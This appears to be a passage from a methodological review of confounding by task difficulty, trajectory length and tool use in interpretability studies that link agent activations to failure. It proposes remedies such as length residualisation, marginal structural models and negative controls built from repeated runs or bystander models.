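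In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show how much a length correction can change a conclusion. They compared six models trained for reasoning against instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). The models reasoned in text without tools, generally with five runs per problem. The researchers estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, using a statistical model that assigns an ability to each language model and a difficulty to each problem.

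While a model writes, its activations trace a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded a point every ten tokens and calculated the path's directness, which is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the total distance travelled. Longer paths tend to be less direct for purely geometric reasons. A random walk of T steps of length 1 covers a distance of T but ends only about √T from its start, so its directness is roughly 1/√T, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

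Harder problems produced longer texts, which made their paths look less direct. To correct for this, the researchers averaged directness over each problem's runs. For each model and layer, they then fitted a line predicting directness from the logarithm of text length and kept the residuals, the gaps between observed directness and the line. They then calculated the rank correlation between these residuals and difficulty.

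For reasoning models on programming problems, the correction changed the median correlation from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had paths that were more direct than their length predicted. The table gives the corrected medians.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

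Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains, but in mathematics the association mostly disappears. The two kinds of model differ clearly only in programming.

The result also depends on how length is corrected for. Replacing the logarithm of length with 1/√length gave very similar results (a rank correlation of 0.96 with the main version). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave results unrelated to the main version (−0.003), and comparing problems within bands of similar length gave results negatively correlated with it (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and their counterparts on programming persisted under all four corrections, but its size varied.

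A second measure, how much the path's local bending varies, was supposed to be more robust. But for reasoning models on programming, its median correlation with difficulty still ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections. The warning about raw geometry is therefore well supported, but the figure of +0.41 is specific to one correction.

Directness showed little remaining association with length, but the check used a rank correlation, which detects only steady rises or falls. A straight line fitted to a curved relation can leave residuals that are high for both short and long texts and low in between, and a rank correlation could miss that pattern. Since difficulty rises with length, the leftover curve could still affect the final result.

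Difficulty partly determines length here, so correcting for length removes any effect that difficulty has through it. The corrected correlation describes the shape of paths of a given length, which suits a question about how models reason. A study of whether a feature causes failure would instead need to adjust for the length up to the point where the feature is read.

### Corrections that are too uncertain for a verdict

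A nuisance baseline can itself go wrong, as Braun found when testing whether activations reveal benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. The natural test is to train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. The two sets may also differ as text, so Braun trained a second classifier on nuisance features, such as length, character patterns and word embeddings, and defined "excess separability" as the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy.

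In simulations without contamination, the false alarm rate was 3% with 96 nuisance features and 99% with 1,200. Because the number of examples was fixed, the weight estimates were worse in the larger nuisance model, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. The probe appeared to add information only because the nuisance model had got worse. An agent researcher who adds hundreds of tool counts to a baseline could have the same problem.

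Braun therefore switched from testing the size of the excess to testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels the nuisance classifier's accuracy. A second correction subtracts the layer profile from two groups of unseen questions, which contamination cannot affect.

Braun gives no verdict in two situations, one of which is when the text of the two sets differs too much. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates older from newer Wikipedia text, a classifier without access to the tested model told the sets apart with an accuracy of about 0.86. The probe's corrected statistic was positive for both models tested, but it could reflect memory, topic or date, and no calculation on those data can determine which. On four better-matched comparisons, the text classifier was near chance and the probe detected nothing.

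The other situation arises when the correction is too noisy. Braun examined a model whose developers had put a random half of a benchmark into its training data, so the two halves differed only by chance. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075. The correction came from a random split of the unseen questions, and across eight repeats of the split it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test's null distribution. Including this variation raised p to 0.0745. The result had already looked odd because it came from questions repeated 7 times in training, while those repeated 50 times showed no significant effect.

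The second rule applies directly to agent studies. A length correction is an estimate, so researchers should refit it in every bootstrap sample or permutation instead of treating it as known. Applied literally, the first rule would rule out most pooled studies, because difficulty alone separates failed from successful runs with a pooled AUROC above 0.9 in several collections. No agent study has yet adopted either rule as a condition for reporting a result.

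### Balancing the data before the analysis

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, adjusted by choosing which cases to analyse. They asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. A model might answer from knowledge or rely on a shortcut, such as choosing the more famous river or the one mentioned first. In natural data the longest rivers also tend to be famous, so knowledge and the fame shortcut often give the same answer.

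The researchers gave each comparison four yes-or-no labels: whether the larger item was more popular, whether it came first, whether its name was closer to words like "longest" in a standard word embedding, and whether the model's own numerical estimates ranked the pair correctly. For each wording of the question, they counted the cases in the rarest of the 16 label combinations and drew that many from each of the others. In this subset, each label is independent of the other three, so a simple risk ratio for one label no longer includes the effects of the rest.

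Order had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. The corresponding ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Lehmann and colleagues stress that balancing protects only against the cues they measured, and they use E-values to consider cues they did not measure.

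Balancing can discard most of the data. For Llama3-8B on country populations, 96 of 4,699 comparisons remained, one for each of the 16 combinations in each of the six question wordings. For Llama3-1B on the same topic, 90 remained, which cannot be divided equally among the 16 combinations. Lehmann and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals after combining the topics, but some individual subsets are fragile.

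An agent researcher could balance runs in the same way by feature, elapsed length, difficulty and earlier tool errors. If only three of 1,000 runs combined an active feature with a hard task, a short history and many errors, the balanced set would have at most 48 runs. Its hard tasks would have as many short histories as long ones. If the feature's effect depends on length, the ratio in the balanced set could differ from the ratio in real use.

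### Poor measures leave confounding behind

All these methods need good measurements, and even length is hard to define. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) required five models to install and run the software behind 51 research tasks. It counted each run's length in steps, shell commands and sub-commands, since an agent can chain many operations inside one command.

| Model | Success rate | Commands | Sub-commands | Steps |
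|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 10.4 | 115.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 19.9 | 75.3 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 37.2 | 178.7 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 53.3 | 143.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 55.3 | 84.5 | 57.8 |

Grok's runs had the fewest commands, 10.4 on average, but these contained 115.3 sub-commands, more than Gemini's 84.5. Gemini's runs were long partly because it rarely set a time limit for its commands. The tool often stopped waiting before a command had finished, which added steps without adding work.

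Whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones can depend on the unit of length. For all five models, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones, but GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs took less time (5.8 minutes versus 10.2). Wang and colleagues conclude that length is only a weak signal of success. An analyst adjusting for length should choose the unit by its causal role. Tokens matter for what the model has in its context, but the relevant budget may be in turns or minutes, so a study may need more than one unit.

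Difficulty is also hard to measure. The scale that Gjølbye and colleagues derived from 32 models had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with the official ratings of the programming problems and 0.42 with the official levels of the mathematics problems. Adjusting for one scale could leave much of the variation in the other uncontrolled.

The earlier example shows how much wrong difficulty labels matter. Suppose one in five of the 1,000 tasks is mislabeled, with errors equally common among easy and hard tasks, and the feature still has no effect on failure.

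| Label | Failed, feature active | Failed, feature inactive | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" | 72 of 160 (45%) | 78 of 340 (23%) | 1.96 |
| "Hard" | 228 of 340 (67%) | 72 of 160 (45%) | 1.49 |
| Weighted average | 56% | 34% | 1.65 |

Adjusting for a difficulty label that is right 80% of the time removes only about a third of the false excess risk, lowering the ratio from 2.0 to 1.65 when the correct value is 1.0. The feature would also pass a test of incremental value, because it helps identify the mislabelled tasks. A feature that improves on a difficulty baseline may therefore just be a better measure of difficulty.

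### Tool use that is both cause and effect

Tool use is harder to adjust for because it changes as the run proceeds. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable procedures called skills, notes that each decision changes the state on which later decisions depend. Simple comparisons can therefore mislead. In a study by Cho and Park that the review discusses, runs that retrieved a skill did better than runs that did not, but the two groups of runs covered different tasks. On the tasks where agents retrieved skills, they did worse with skills available than without them.

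A two-turn example shows why ordinary regression cannot handle this. Suppose a "confidence" feature is active at turn 1 in a random half of 1,000 runs. When it is active, the agent checks less and gets a tool error in 60% of runs, compared with 20% when it is inactive. An error raises the probability that the feature is active at turn 2 from 25% to 75%. Runs with an error fail 60% of the time, and runs without one fail 20% of the time. The feature at turn 1 therefore causes failures through errors, while the feature at turn 2 has no effect on failure.

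A regression on the two feature readings alone shows a false effect at turn 2. Among runs that were confident at turn 1, 53% fail if the feature is active at turn 2 and 33% fail if it is not, because errors cause both the turn 2 activation and the failure. Adding errors to the regression removes this false effect, but it also removes the real effect of turn 1, which acts entirely through errors. Errors are a confounder for the turn 2 reading and a mediator for the turn 1 reading, so the regression gets one of the two effects wrong whether or not it includes them.

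Inverse probability weighting solves the problem by counting some runs more than others. Each run gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its turn-2 reading, given whether it had an error. After an error, an active reading has a probability of 0.75 and therefore a weight of 1.33, while an inactive reading has a probability of 0.25 and a weight of 4.

| Turn 1 | Error | Turn 2 | Runs | Failed | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted failures |
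|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Active | 225 | 135 | 1.33 | 300 | 180 |
| Active | Yes | Inactive | 75 | 45 | 4 | 300 | 180 |
| Active | No | Active | 50 | 10 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
| Active | No | Inactive | 150 | 30 | 1.33 | 200 | 40 |
| Inactive | Yes | Active | 75 | 45 | 1.33 | 100 | 60 |
| Inactive | Yes | Inactive | 25 | 15 | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Inactive | No | Active | 100 | 20 | 4 | 400 | 80 |
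| Inactive | No | Inactive | 300 | 60 | 1.33 | 400 | 80 |

In the weighted data, errors are equally common whether or not the feature is active at turn 2, so they no longer confound the second reading. Errors remain more common after an active first reading, which preserves the real effect. The failure rate is 44% when the feature is active at turn 1 and 28% when it is not, regardless of turn 2. The risk ratio for "active at both turns" versus "active at neither" is the correct 1.57, compared with 2.28 without adjustment for errors and 1.0 after ordinary adjustment.

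A marginal structural model is a regression of the outcome on the feature's history, fitted to data weighted this way. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives the version for two time points. This version replaces the 1 in each weight with the probability of the reading given earlier readings alone, which keeps the weights smaller. The first run type in the table would get a weight of 0.55/0.75 = 0.73 instead of 1.33. If the first reading also depends on something, such as task difficulty, the weight includes a similar ratio for that reading. A few runs with very large weights can still dominate the fit, so analysts often cap weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, as *DeepBlip* (2025) describes.

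Nobody appears to have fitted a marginal structural model to agent activations, so this use is only a proposal. The closest examples come from medicine. *Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (2025), for instance, studies sleep and cognition in adolescents, with many confounders measured at two time points. An agent's history would also contain many possible confounders.

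Zhang lists two conditions for drawing such causal comparisons from logs. Sequential ignorability means that, given the recorded history, nothing else affects both the current reading and the outcome. Positivity means that both values of the reading are possible for every such history, just as two patients with the same medical records can receive different treatments. But the text a model has read determines its activations, apart from small numerical differences. If the history is the complete transcript, only one value of the reading is possible, so positivity fails.

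The analyst must therefore summarise the history, for example by the number of errors and tokens so far. A short summary omits confounders, but if the summary is detailed, almost no runs share a history and differ in the feature. The same trade-off affects stratification and matching, and it makes adjustment harder for activations than for most medical treatments.

### Features that nearly encode length

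The trade-off is acute for length because models represent it clearly. *LARFT* (2026) reports that the length of the current text can be read from a model's early layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that activations also predict how much text remains. For Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems, a probe's average error was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for a constant guess.

If length explains a share R² of a feature's variance, adjusting for length multiplies the variance of the feature's estimated coefficient by about 1/(1 − R²). To keep the same precision, the study needs twice as many runs when R² is 0.5 and 50 times as many when it is 0.98. The R² of 0.98 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reported measures how well the whole activation vector predicts length, not how much of one feature's variance length explains. A single feature may have little to do with length, so before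 adjusting, researchers should calculate R² for the feature they study and plot the feature's values against length.

When long runs nearly always have the feature and short runs nearly always lack it, stratification and matching leave few comparable runs. Regression still produces an estimate, but only by extending the fitted line into a region without data.

Adjustment can also remove a real effect. Suppose a feature that represents being lost becomes active at turn 3 and makes the agent open file after file. By turn 10, the context is so full that the agent overlooks the original instructions. The feature caused the high token count, so adjusting for token count hides the damage, even though the tokens came before a reading of the feature taken at turn 10. Inoue and colleagues call this the confounder-mediator dilemma and note a common recommendation to report results both with and without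 the adjustment when the order of events is unclear. If the two results differ, the data alone cannot show which is closer to the truth. Reading the feature before the context fills up may show which came first.

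## Negative controls

Adjustment removes confounding only by variables that the researcher has measured well. A negative control can expose the confounding that remains. The researcher repeats the analysis but replaces one variable with another, chosen so that a causal effect is impossible. If an association still appears, something other than a causal effect produced it.

### The two conditions

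Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory researchers, who run an experiment without its key ingredient to check that nothing happens. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate the definition as two conditions. A negative control outcome is a variable that the exposure (in agent studies, the feature) cannot affect, but that shares the confounders that could link the exposure to the real outcome. A negative control exposure cannot affect the outcome, but shares confounders with the real exposure.

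Flu vaccine research provides an example. Vaccinated older people go to hospital less often during the flu season. Hospital stays before the season can serve as a control outcome, because a flu vaccine should make no difference when no flu is circulating. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which the link between vaccination and hospital stays was virtually the same before the season as during it, which suggests that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Injuries can also serve as a control outcome, as *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* notes, because a flu vaccine does not prevent falls.

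*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives tomorrow's air pollution as an example of a control exposure for studying the effect of today's pollution on deaths. Tomorrow's pollution cannot cause deaths today, but it shares the season and much of the weather with today's pollution.

The second condition is harder to defend because no test can confirm it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias.

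Most researchers use negative controls to detect bias. Bots and colleagues recommend specifying in advance the suspected bias, its direction, and what will count as a null result. Other methods also use the control association to correct the estimate, which requires more assumptions.

### Shuffled labels, random directions and control tasks

Interpretability researchers already use controls, but most of these don't test for the effects of trajectory length, task difficulty or tool use. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran their probes on shuffled labels and on random noise. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared its steering direction with a random direction and with one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. These checks show whether the procedure itself creates a signal.

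Shuffling the outcomes does not control for difficulty or length. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where difficulty alone produced a risk ratio of 2.0, shuffling the outcomes across all the runs gives about 225 failures in each group of 500, a risk ratio of 1.0. A feature that itself doubled the risk would also give 1.0 after shuffling. A shuffled outcome meets the first condition for a negative control, because the feature cannot affect it, but fails the second, because shuffling also removes the outcome's link to difficulty.

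Hewitt and Liang's (2019) control tasks address a different worry, that a powerful probe may memorise a label for each word. They give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label, so its selectivity, the real-task score minus the control-task score, shows how much of its performance goes beyond memorisation.

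*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses negative controls for a nuisance variable, a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether a state will help a model when patched in. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate.

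Agent researchers could do the same with tasks instead of positions. If they shuffle outcomes only among runs of the same task, each task keeps its failure rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn difficulty. Its pooled AUROC would show how well a probe can score using difficulty alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues already shuffle within tasks, but only to test whether a within-task AUROC differs from chance.

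The term "negative control" can also refer to testing a procedure on a different population. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), a study of recursive language models, applies its layer-removal procedure to ordinary transformers as well, where the suspected artefacts should not occur. This test does not check for confounding among the original runs.

### Control outcomes in simulated experiments

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies negative control outcomes, a method from epidemiology, to language models that simulate people. In a simulated experiment, the researcher gives a model a short persona, such as a 30-year-old man, and runs the same persona through two conditions, so the design looks like a randomised trial. But the model infers whatever the persona leaves out partly from the condition, so it may simulate a different person in each one. For example,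 a persona who talks to a technical fitness coach may become a serious athlete.

In one experiment, an assistant discussed a book or film positively or negatively with a simulated user, who then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Lin and colleagues also asked, in separate branches of the conversation, for the user's race, citizenship, party and ideology, which such a chat could not change in a real person. They measured the total variation distance between the two sets of answers, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

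The distances were substantial for most models. Lin and colleagues then added attributes to the personas, round by round. In a survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distances for several models, but the distances eventually fell. Questions closely related to the experiment reduced them more. The estimated effects also shifted over the early rounds and then levelled off, as expected if the drift had been biasing them.

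The raw distances need a baseline, because random variation makes them positive even without drift. When a persona's answers to a question split evenly, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition, and about 0.25 with the five trials used for Gemini 3 Flash.

The study also shows that good controls are hard to choose. In the book experiment, race and similar attributes barely changed for some models while the estimated effect kept changing, so those controls missed part of the drift. Whether the user had heard of the book was a more sensitive control, but the conversation might affect how a real person answers that question, which would break the first condition.

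### A control bank for benchmark audits

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) used negative controls in an audit of benchmark contamination. They compared a model's accuracy on a public question with its accuracy on two fresh rewrites that need the same answer. A model that has memorised the public wording should do better on it, but it may also do better because the rewrites are slightly harder or clumsier. To measure the effect of rewriting, they wrote new questions that had never been public and rewrote those too. Because no model has seen these questions, memorisation cannot explain a gap in accuracy between their versions.

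Opoku and Banahene let the effect of rewriting differ between the two sets of questions by up to a stated amount ρ, the transport radius. If the public gap lies between L and U and the control gap between l and u, the part due to exposure lies between L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ. In simulations where the true mismatch was 0.05, intervals built with ρ = 0 contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time, compared with 99.97% for intervals built with ρ = 0.05.

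An audit of five open models on two benchmarks found no clear advantage for the public wording in any of the ten model-benchmark combinations. The control sets were small, at 60 and 40 questions, and the resulting intervals were 0.23 to 0.44 wide. Treating one control gap of −0.088, measured on 40 questions, as exact would have turned a null result into a positive one. The final interval should include the error in a control association, just as it should include the error in a length correction.

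They also planted contamination to see what the audit could detect. Training four models on the wording of 100 questions raised accuracy by 25 points on that wording, but also by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference, about 6 points, so it missed an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). A null result is therefore weak evidence about contamination as a whole, however good the control set is.

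### The outcome of another run

No study described here uses negative controls to test whether an internal feature of an agent causes its failures. The three controls below are proposals, although researchers have made related comparisons for other purposes.

The simplest negative control pairs a feature from one run with the outcome of a second run of the same task by the same model. If the runs share no memory or files, nothing that happens in the first can affect the second. The runs still share the task description, the codebase and the model's ability at that kind of task, so the control can detect confounding by the task. It can't detect confounding that arises during a run from chance events the two runs don't share, such as a tool call that times out.

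Two invented examples show how to interpret the result. In both, a model attempts each of 1,000 tasks twice, and the feature is active in 20% of runs on half the tasks and in 80% of runs on the other half. In the "difficulty only" case, the failure rates are 20% and 70%, as in the earlier example, and the feature has no effect on failure. In the "real effect" case, all the tasks are equally hard, and runs fail 60% of the time when the feature is active and 30% when it is not.

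| Failure rate, feature active versus inactive in run 1 | Difficulty only | Real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (the ordinary analysis) | 60% versus 30%, ratio 2.0 | 60% versus 30%, ratio 2.0 |
| Run 2 (the negative control) | 60% versus 30%, ratio 2.0 | 50% versus 40%, ratio 1.27 |

The ordinary analysis cannot tell the cases apart, but the control can. When the control ratio is as large as the ordinary one, the feature's link to failure belongs entirely to the task. When it is smaller, part of the link belongs to the individual run. If F is the feature, Y the outcome and the subscript the run, then

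Cov(F₁, Y₁) − Cov(F₁, Y₂) = the average covariance of F and Y within a task,

provided that runs of a task are independent of each other. In the real-effect case, the difference in failure rates is 30 points in the ordinary analysis and 10.8 points in the control, so 19.2 points come from variation within tasks.

The ratio is 1.27 even though this case has no confounding. The feature is active in run 1 mostly on tasks where it is also active in run 2, and there it causes run 2 to fail. A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove confounding. A ratio of 1.0 is more useful because it is evidence against confounding by the task, which would normally move the ratio away from 1.

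Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues come close to this control when they predict a run's outcome from the failure rate of the unit's other runs. On LiveClawBench, that predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for the current transcript and 0.923 for both together. The outcomes of other runs provide most of the task-level information that a control needs. Other models' outcomes can also provide it. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure of five other models on a question predicted a model's failure with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states.

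### The same feature in another run

The feature in another run can also serve as a control exposure. The researcher tests whether the feature in run 2 predicts the outcome of run 1 when run 1's own feature value is held constant. This removes the ambiguity, because the feature can affect run 1's outcome only through its value in run 1. The same invented data give the following failure rates.

| Feature in run 1 | Feature in run 2 | Tasks | Run 1 failed, difficulty only | Run 1 failed, real effect |
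|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 340 | 67% | 60% |
| Active | Inactive | 160 | 45% | 60% |
| Inactive | Active | 160 | 45% | 30% |
| Inactive | Inactive | 340 | 23% | 30% |

In the difficulty-only case, run 2's feature still predicts run 1's failure (67% versus 45%, and 45% versus 23%) because it is correlated with task difficulty. In the real-effect case, it adds no predictive information beyond run 1's own feature. A remaining association therefore points to confounding by the task, while a null result suggests that run 1's own feature accounts for the task-level link.

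This control detects and misses the same confounders as using another run's outcome does. It needs a feature that varies between runs of a task. A feature read from the prompt has the same value in every run, so the two middle rows would be empty. If the feature affects the outcome over many turns, a reading at one turn may not capture all of run 1's exposure, and run 2's feature could then predict run 1's failure without any confounding.

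### A bystander that reads the transcript

A researcher could take a control exposure from a bystander model, which reads the transcript up to the turn of interest but takes no part in the task. The researcher looks for the corresponding feature in the bystander's activations, which cannot have affected the outcome. Unlike a control from a second run, this one reflects the original run's length, tool errors and timeouts as well as the task. It misses causes that the transcript does not reveal, such as a weakness specific to the acting model.

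If the bystander's feature predicts failure as accurately as the acting model's, the prediction does not depend on anything private to the acting model. The acting model's feature could still cause failures, because both models may compute the same quantity while only one acts on it. The feature may also have influenced the acting model's earlier text, which the bystander reads. As with the feature from another run, the test is cleaner if the researcher holds the acting model's feature constant.

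An advantage for the acting model can also have more than one explanation. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on single questions without tools. They trained probes to predict whether one of three models would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the two kinds of probe usually did about equally well. Where a model's own activations did better, they were also better at predicting other models' success, so that model seemed to have better representations in general. Studies therefore need to test each model both as the one acting and as the one whose activations are used to predict another model's success.

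The two models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions, so signs in the bystander model's activations that it will succeed can also predict the target model's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had a significant advantage of about 5% on factual questions in all nine comparisons, but none in mathematics. This selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because the target fails whenever the bystander succeeds, which makes signs of the bystander's success misleading about the target.

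Training a model to describe behaviour allows a similar test. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict its own behaviour and the other's. The outside model predicted a model's behaviour as well as that model did itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also compares an observer that shares the acting model's weights with larger outside models trained on the same data.

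Research on agents has used bystander models as predictors rather than as controls. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gave a small model the dialogue from bargaining and negotiation games between other agents. When 16 earlier games by the target agent were available, the small model's hidden states raised the AUROC for predicting whether that agent would accept an offer by about four points. A bystander's activations can evidently contain useful information about another agent's next move.

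The closest test on failed runs uses a weaker text baseline, a sentence encoder that reads the agent's messages. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored 660 customer service runs by how far the agent's activations strayed from those of successful runs. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.551 for the same approach with the sentence encoder. After correcting for transcript length, they got 0.679 and 0.543.

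This does not show that the agent's activations held private information. The sentence encoder is a much smaller model than the agent, and its score depended heavily on which model simulated the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model in that role, the encoder's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation score rose slightly from 0.781 to 0.810. A language model as capable as the agent would be a fairer bystander.

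### Calibrating p-values against many controls

One negative control gives one estimate of bias. Empirical calibration uses dozens of them to estimate how large bias tends to be in a given kind of study, then judges the real result against that. Schuemie and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 37 control drugs in one example and 67 in another. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* used 38 treatments with no known effect on aneurysms, including vitamin C and a hay fever drug.

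The analyst estimates a log risk ratio for each control and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the estimates, allowing for their sampling error. If the real estimate is b with standard error s, the calibrated one-sided p-value is

p = 1 − Φ((b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* derives this from the assumption that the bias in the real estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls.

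Suppose a feature has a risk ratio of 2.0, so b = 0.69, with s = 0.15. The ordinary p-value is about 0.000002. If the controls have μ = 0.40 and σ = 0.25, the calibrated p-value is 0.16. A ratio of 2.0 would not be unusual in that study for a feature with no effect.

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of features as candidate negative controls, but their validity is hard to establish. Drug researchers can check trials, case reports and product labels before declaring a drug harmless, but a feature's name is only a guess about what it represents. Even a feature that tracks French text might affect how an agent handles a French bug report.

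Experiments could establish which features have no effect, but they would require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 45%, a study needs about 1,560 runs with the feature removed and another 1,560 with it intact. Testing 38 features against one shared comparison group would take about 61,000 runs and could still miss effects smaller than five percentage points.

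The bias in question must also affect the controls. Features picked at random may have little to do with difficulty or length, which would make the bias look too small. Better controls would match the feature under study in layer, in how often they are active and in how strongly they correlate with elapsed length. Ten features that activate together would count as fewer than ten independent controls.

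Reading the dictionary in other runs of the same task removes the need to prove that each feature has no effect, since a feature in one run cannot affect another. This is also a proposal, and it would calibrate only against bias from the task. Bots and colleagues warn that calibration makes real effects harder to detect, and that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if the controls do not reflect the true bias.

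### Correcting bias with a pair of controls

A control outcome and a control exposure together can correct a biased estimate as well as detect the bias. This method is called double negative control or confounding bridge. The analyst uses the control exposure to estimate how strongly the confounder affects the real outcome relative to the control outcome, and can then convert the bias in the control outcome into the bias in the real one.

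Three runs of each task would supply what the method needs. Run 1 provides the feature and the outcome under study, run 2 the control exposure and run 3 the control outcome. If the feature and the confounder have additive effects,

E[Y₁ | F₁, F₂] = constant + θF₁ + k·E[Y₃ | F₁, F₂],

where θ is the feature's true effect and k is the conversion factor.

Suppose that runs without the feature active fail 20% of the time on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and that activating the feature adds 15 points to both rates. As before, the feature is active in 20% of runs on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. The ordinary comparison gives a failure rate of 59% when the feature is active and 26% when it is inactive, a difference of 33 points.

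| Feature in run 1 | Feature in run 2 | Run 1 failed | Run 3 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 63.2% | 59.7% |
| Active | Inactive | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Inactive | Active | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Inactive | Inactive | 21.8% | 25.3% |

The top two rows differ only in run 2's feature, which cannot affect the other runs. Failure is still 13.2 points higher in run 1 and 17.2 points higher in run 3 when the feature is present, because it is more common on harder tasks. The factor k for converting difficulty differences from run 3 to run 1 is therefore 13.2/17.2, or 0.77. The first and third rows differ in run 1's feature, and their failure rates differ by 28.2 points in run 1 and 17.2 points in run 3. The difference in run 3 must come from difficulty, which accounts for 0.77 × 17.2 = 13.2 points in run 1. The remaining 15 points are the true effect of run 1's feature.

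The answer is exact because the example meets every assumption. Real tasks can differ in many ways, and a single pair of controls may not capture them all. Comparing runs within each task would also give 15 points here, without assuming that the effects are additive. The pair's main advantage is that it works on a large set of tasks with only three runs each, including tasks where all three runs fail.

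A pair of negative controls that also covered confounding within the run would be more valuable but is hard to find. *Negative Control Proximal Causal Learning*, a set of slides from the Sentinel Initiative, pairs future air pollution with past health. An earlier tool error might be the agent equivalent of past health, but it cannot serve as a control outcome because it stays in the model's context and can change the feature directly.

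A single control outcome can also support a correction, under stronger assumptions. The control outcome calibration approach regresses the control outcome on the feature and the real outcome, with coefficients β₁ and β₂, and estimates the effect as −β₁/β₂. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) shows that this estimate is wrong if the effect varies between individuals or if the outcome is measured with random error.

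### False reassurance and false alarms

Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that negative controls can both miss confounding and signal it where there is none. A null result may reflect two biases that cancel. Suppose a feature is more common on hard tasks but also makes runs longer. Keeping only runs that reach turn 20 would tend to associate it with easier tasks, as with the "confusion" feature described earlier. This could offset the feature's original association with hard tasks, in which case the control would show no association. Repeating the analysis at turn 5, when few runs have ended, could make the association reappear.

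They also point out that a small bias in the control may accompany a large bias in the real analysis. This is less of a problem when the control is the outcome of another run, which has the same scale and the same relation to the task as the real outcome. It remains a problem when the control is a bystander, whose feature may respond to difficulty or length much more weakly than the acting model's. A researcher can check the sensitivity of any control by applying it to a probe that should fail, such as one trained to recognise hard tasks. If that probe shows no link with the outcomes of other runs, the test is too weak for a null result to be reassuring.

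Selecting tasks by their outcomes can cause false alarms. Researchers who study repeated runs often keep only tasks with both a success and a failure. With two runs per task, this makes run 2's outcome always the opposite of run 1's. In the real-effect example, the control ratio is 1.27 across all tasks but 0.67 among those with mixed outcomes. The analyst should compute the control before discarding any tasks.

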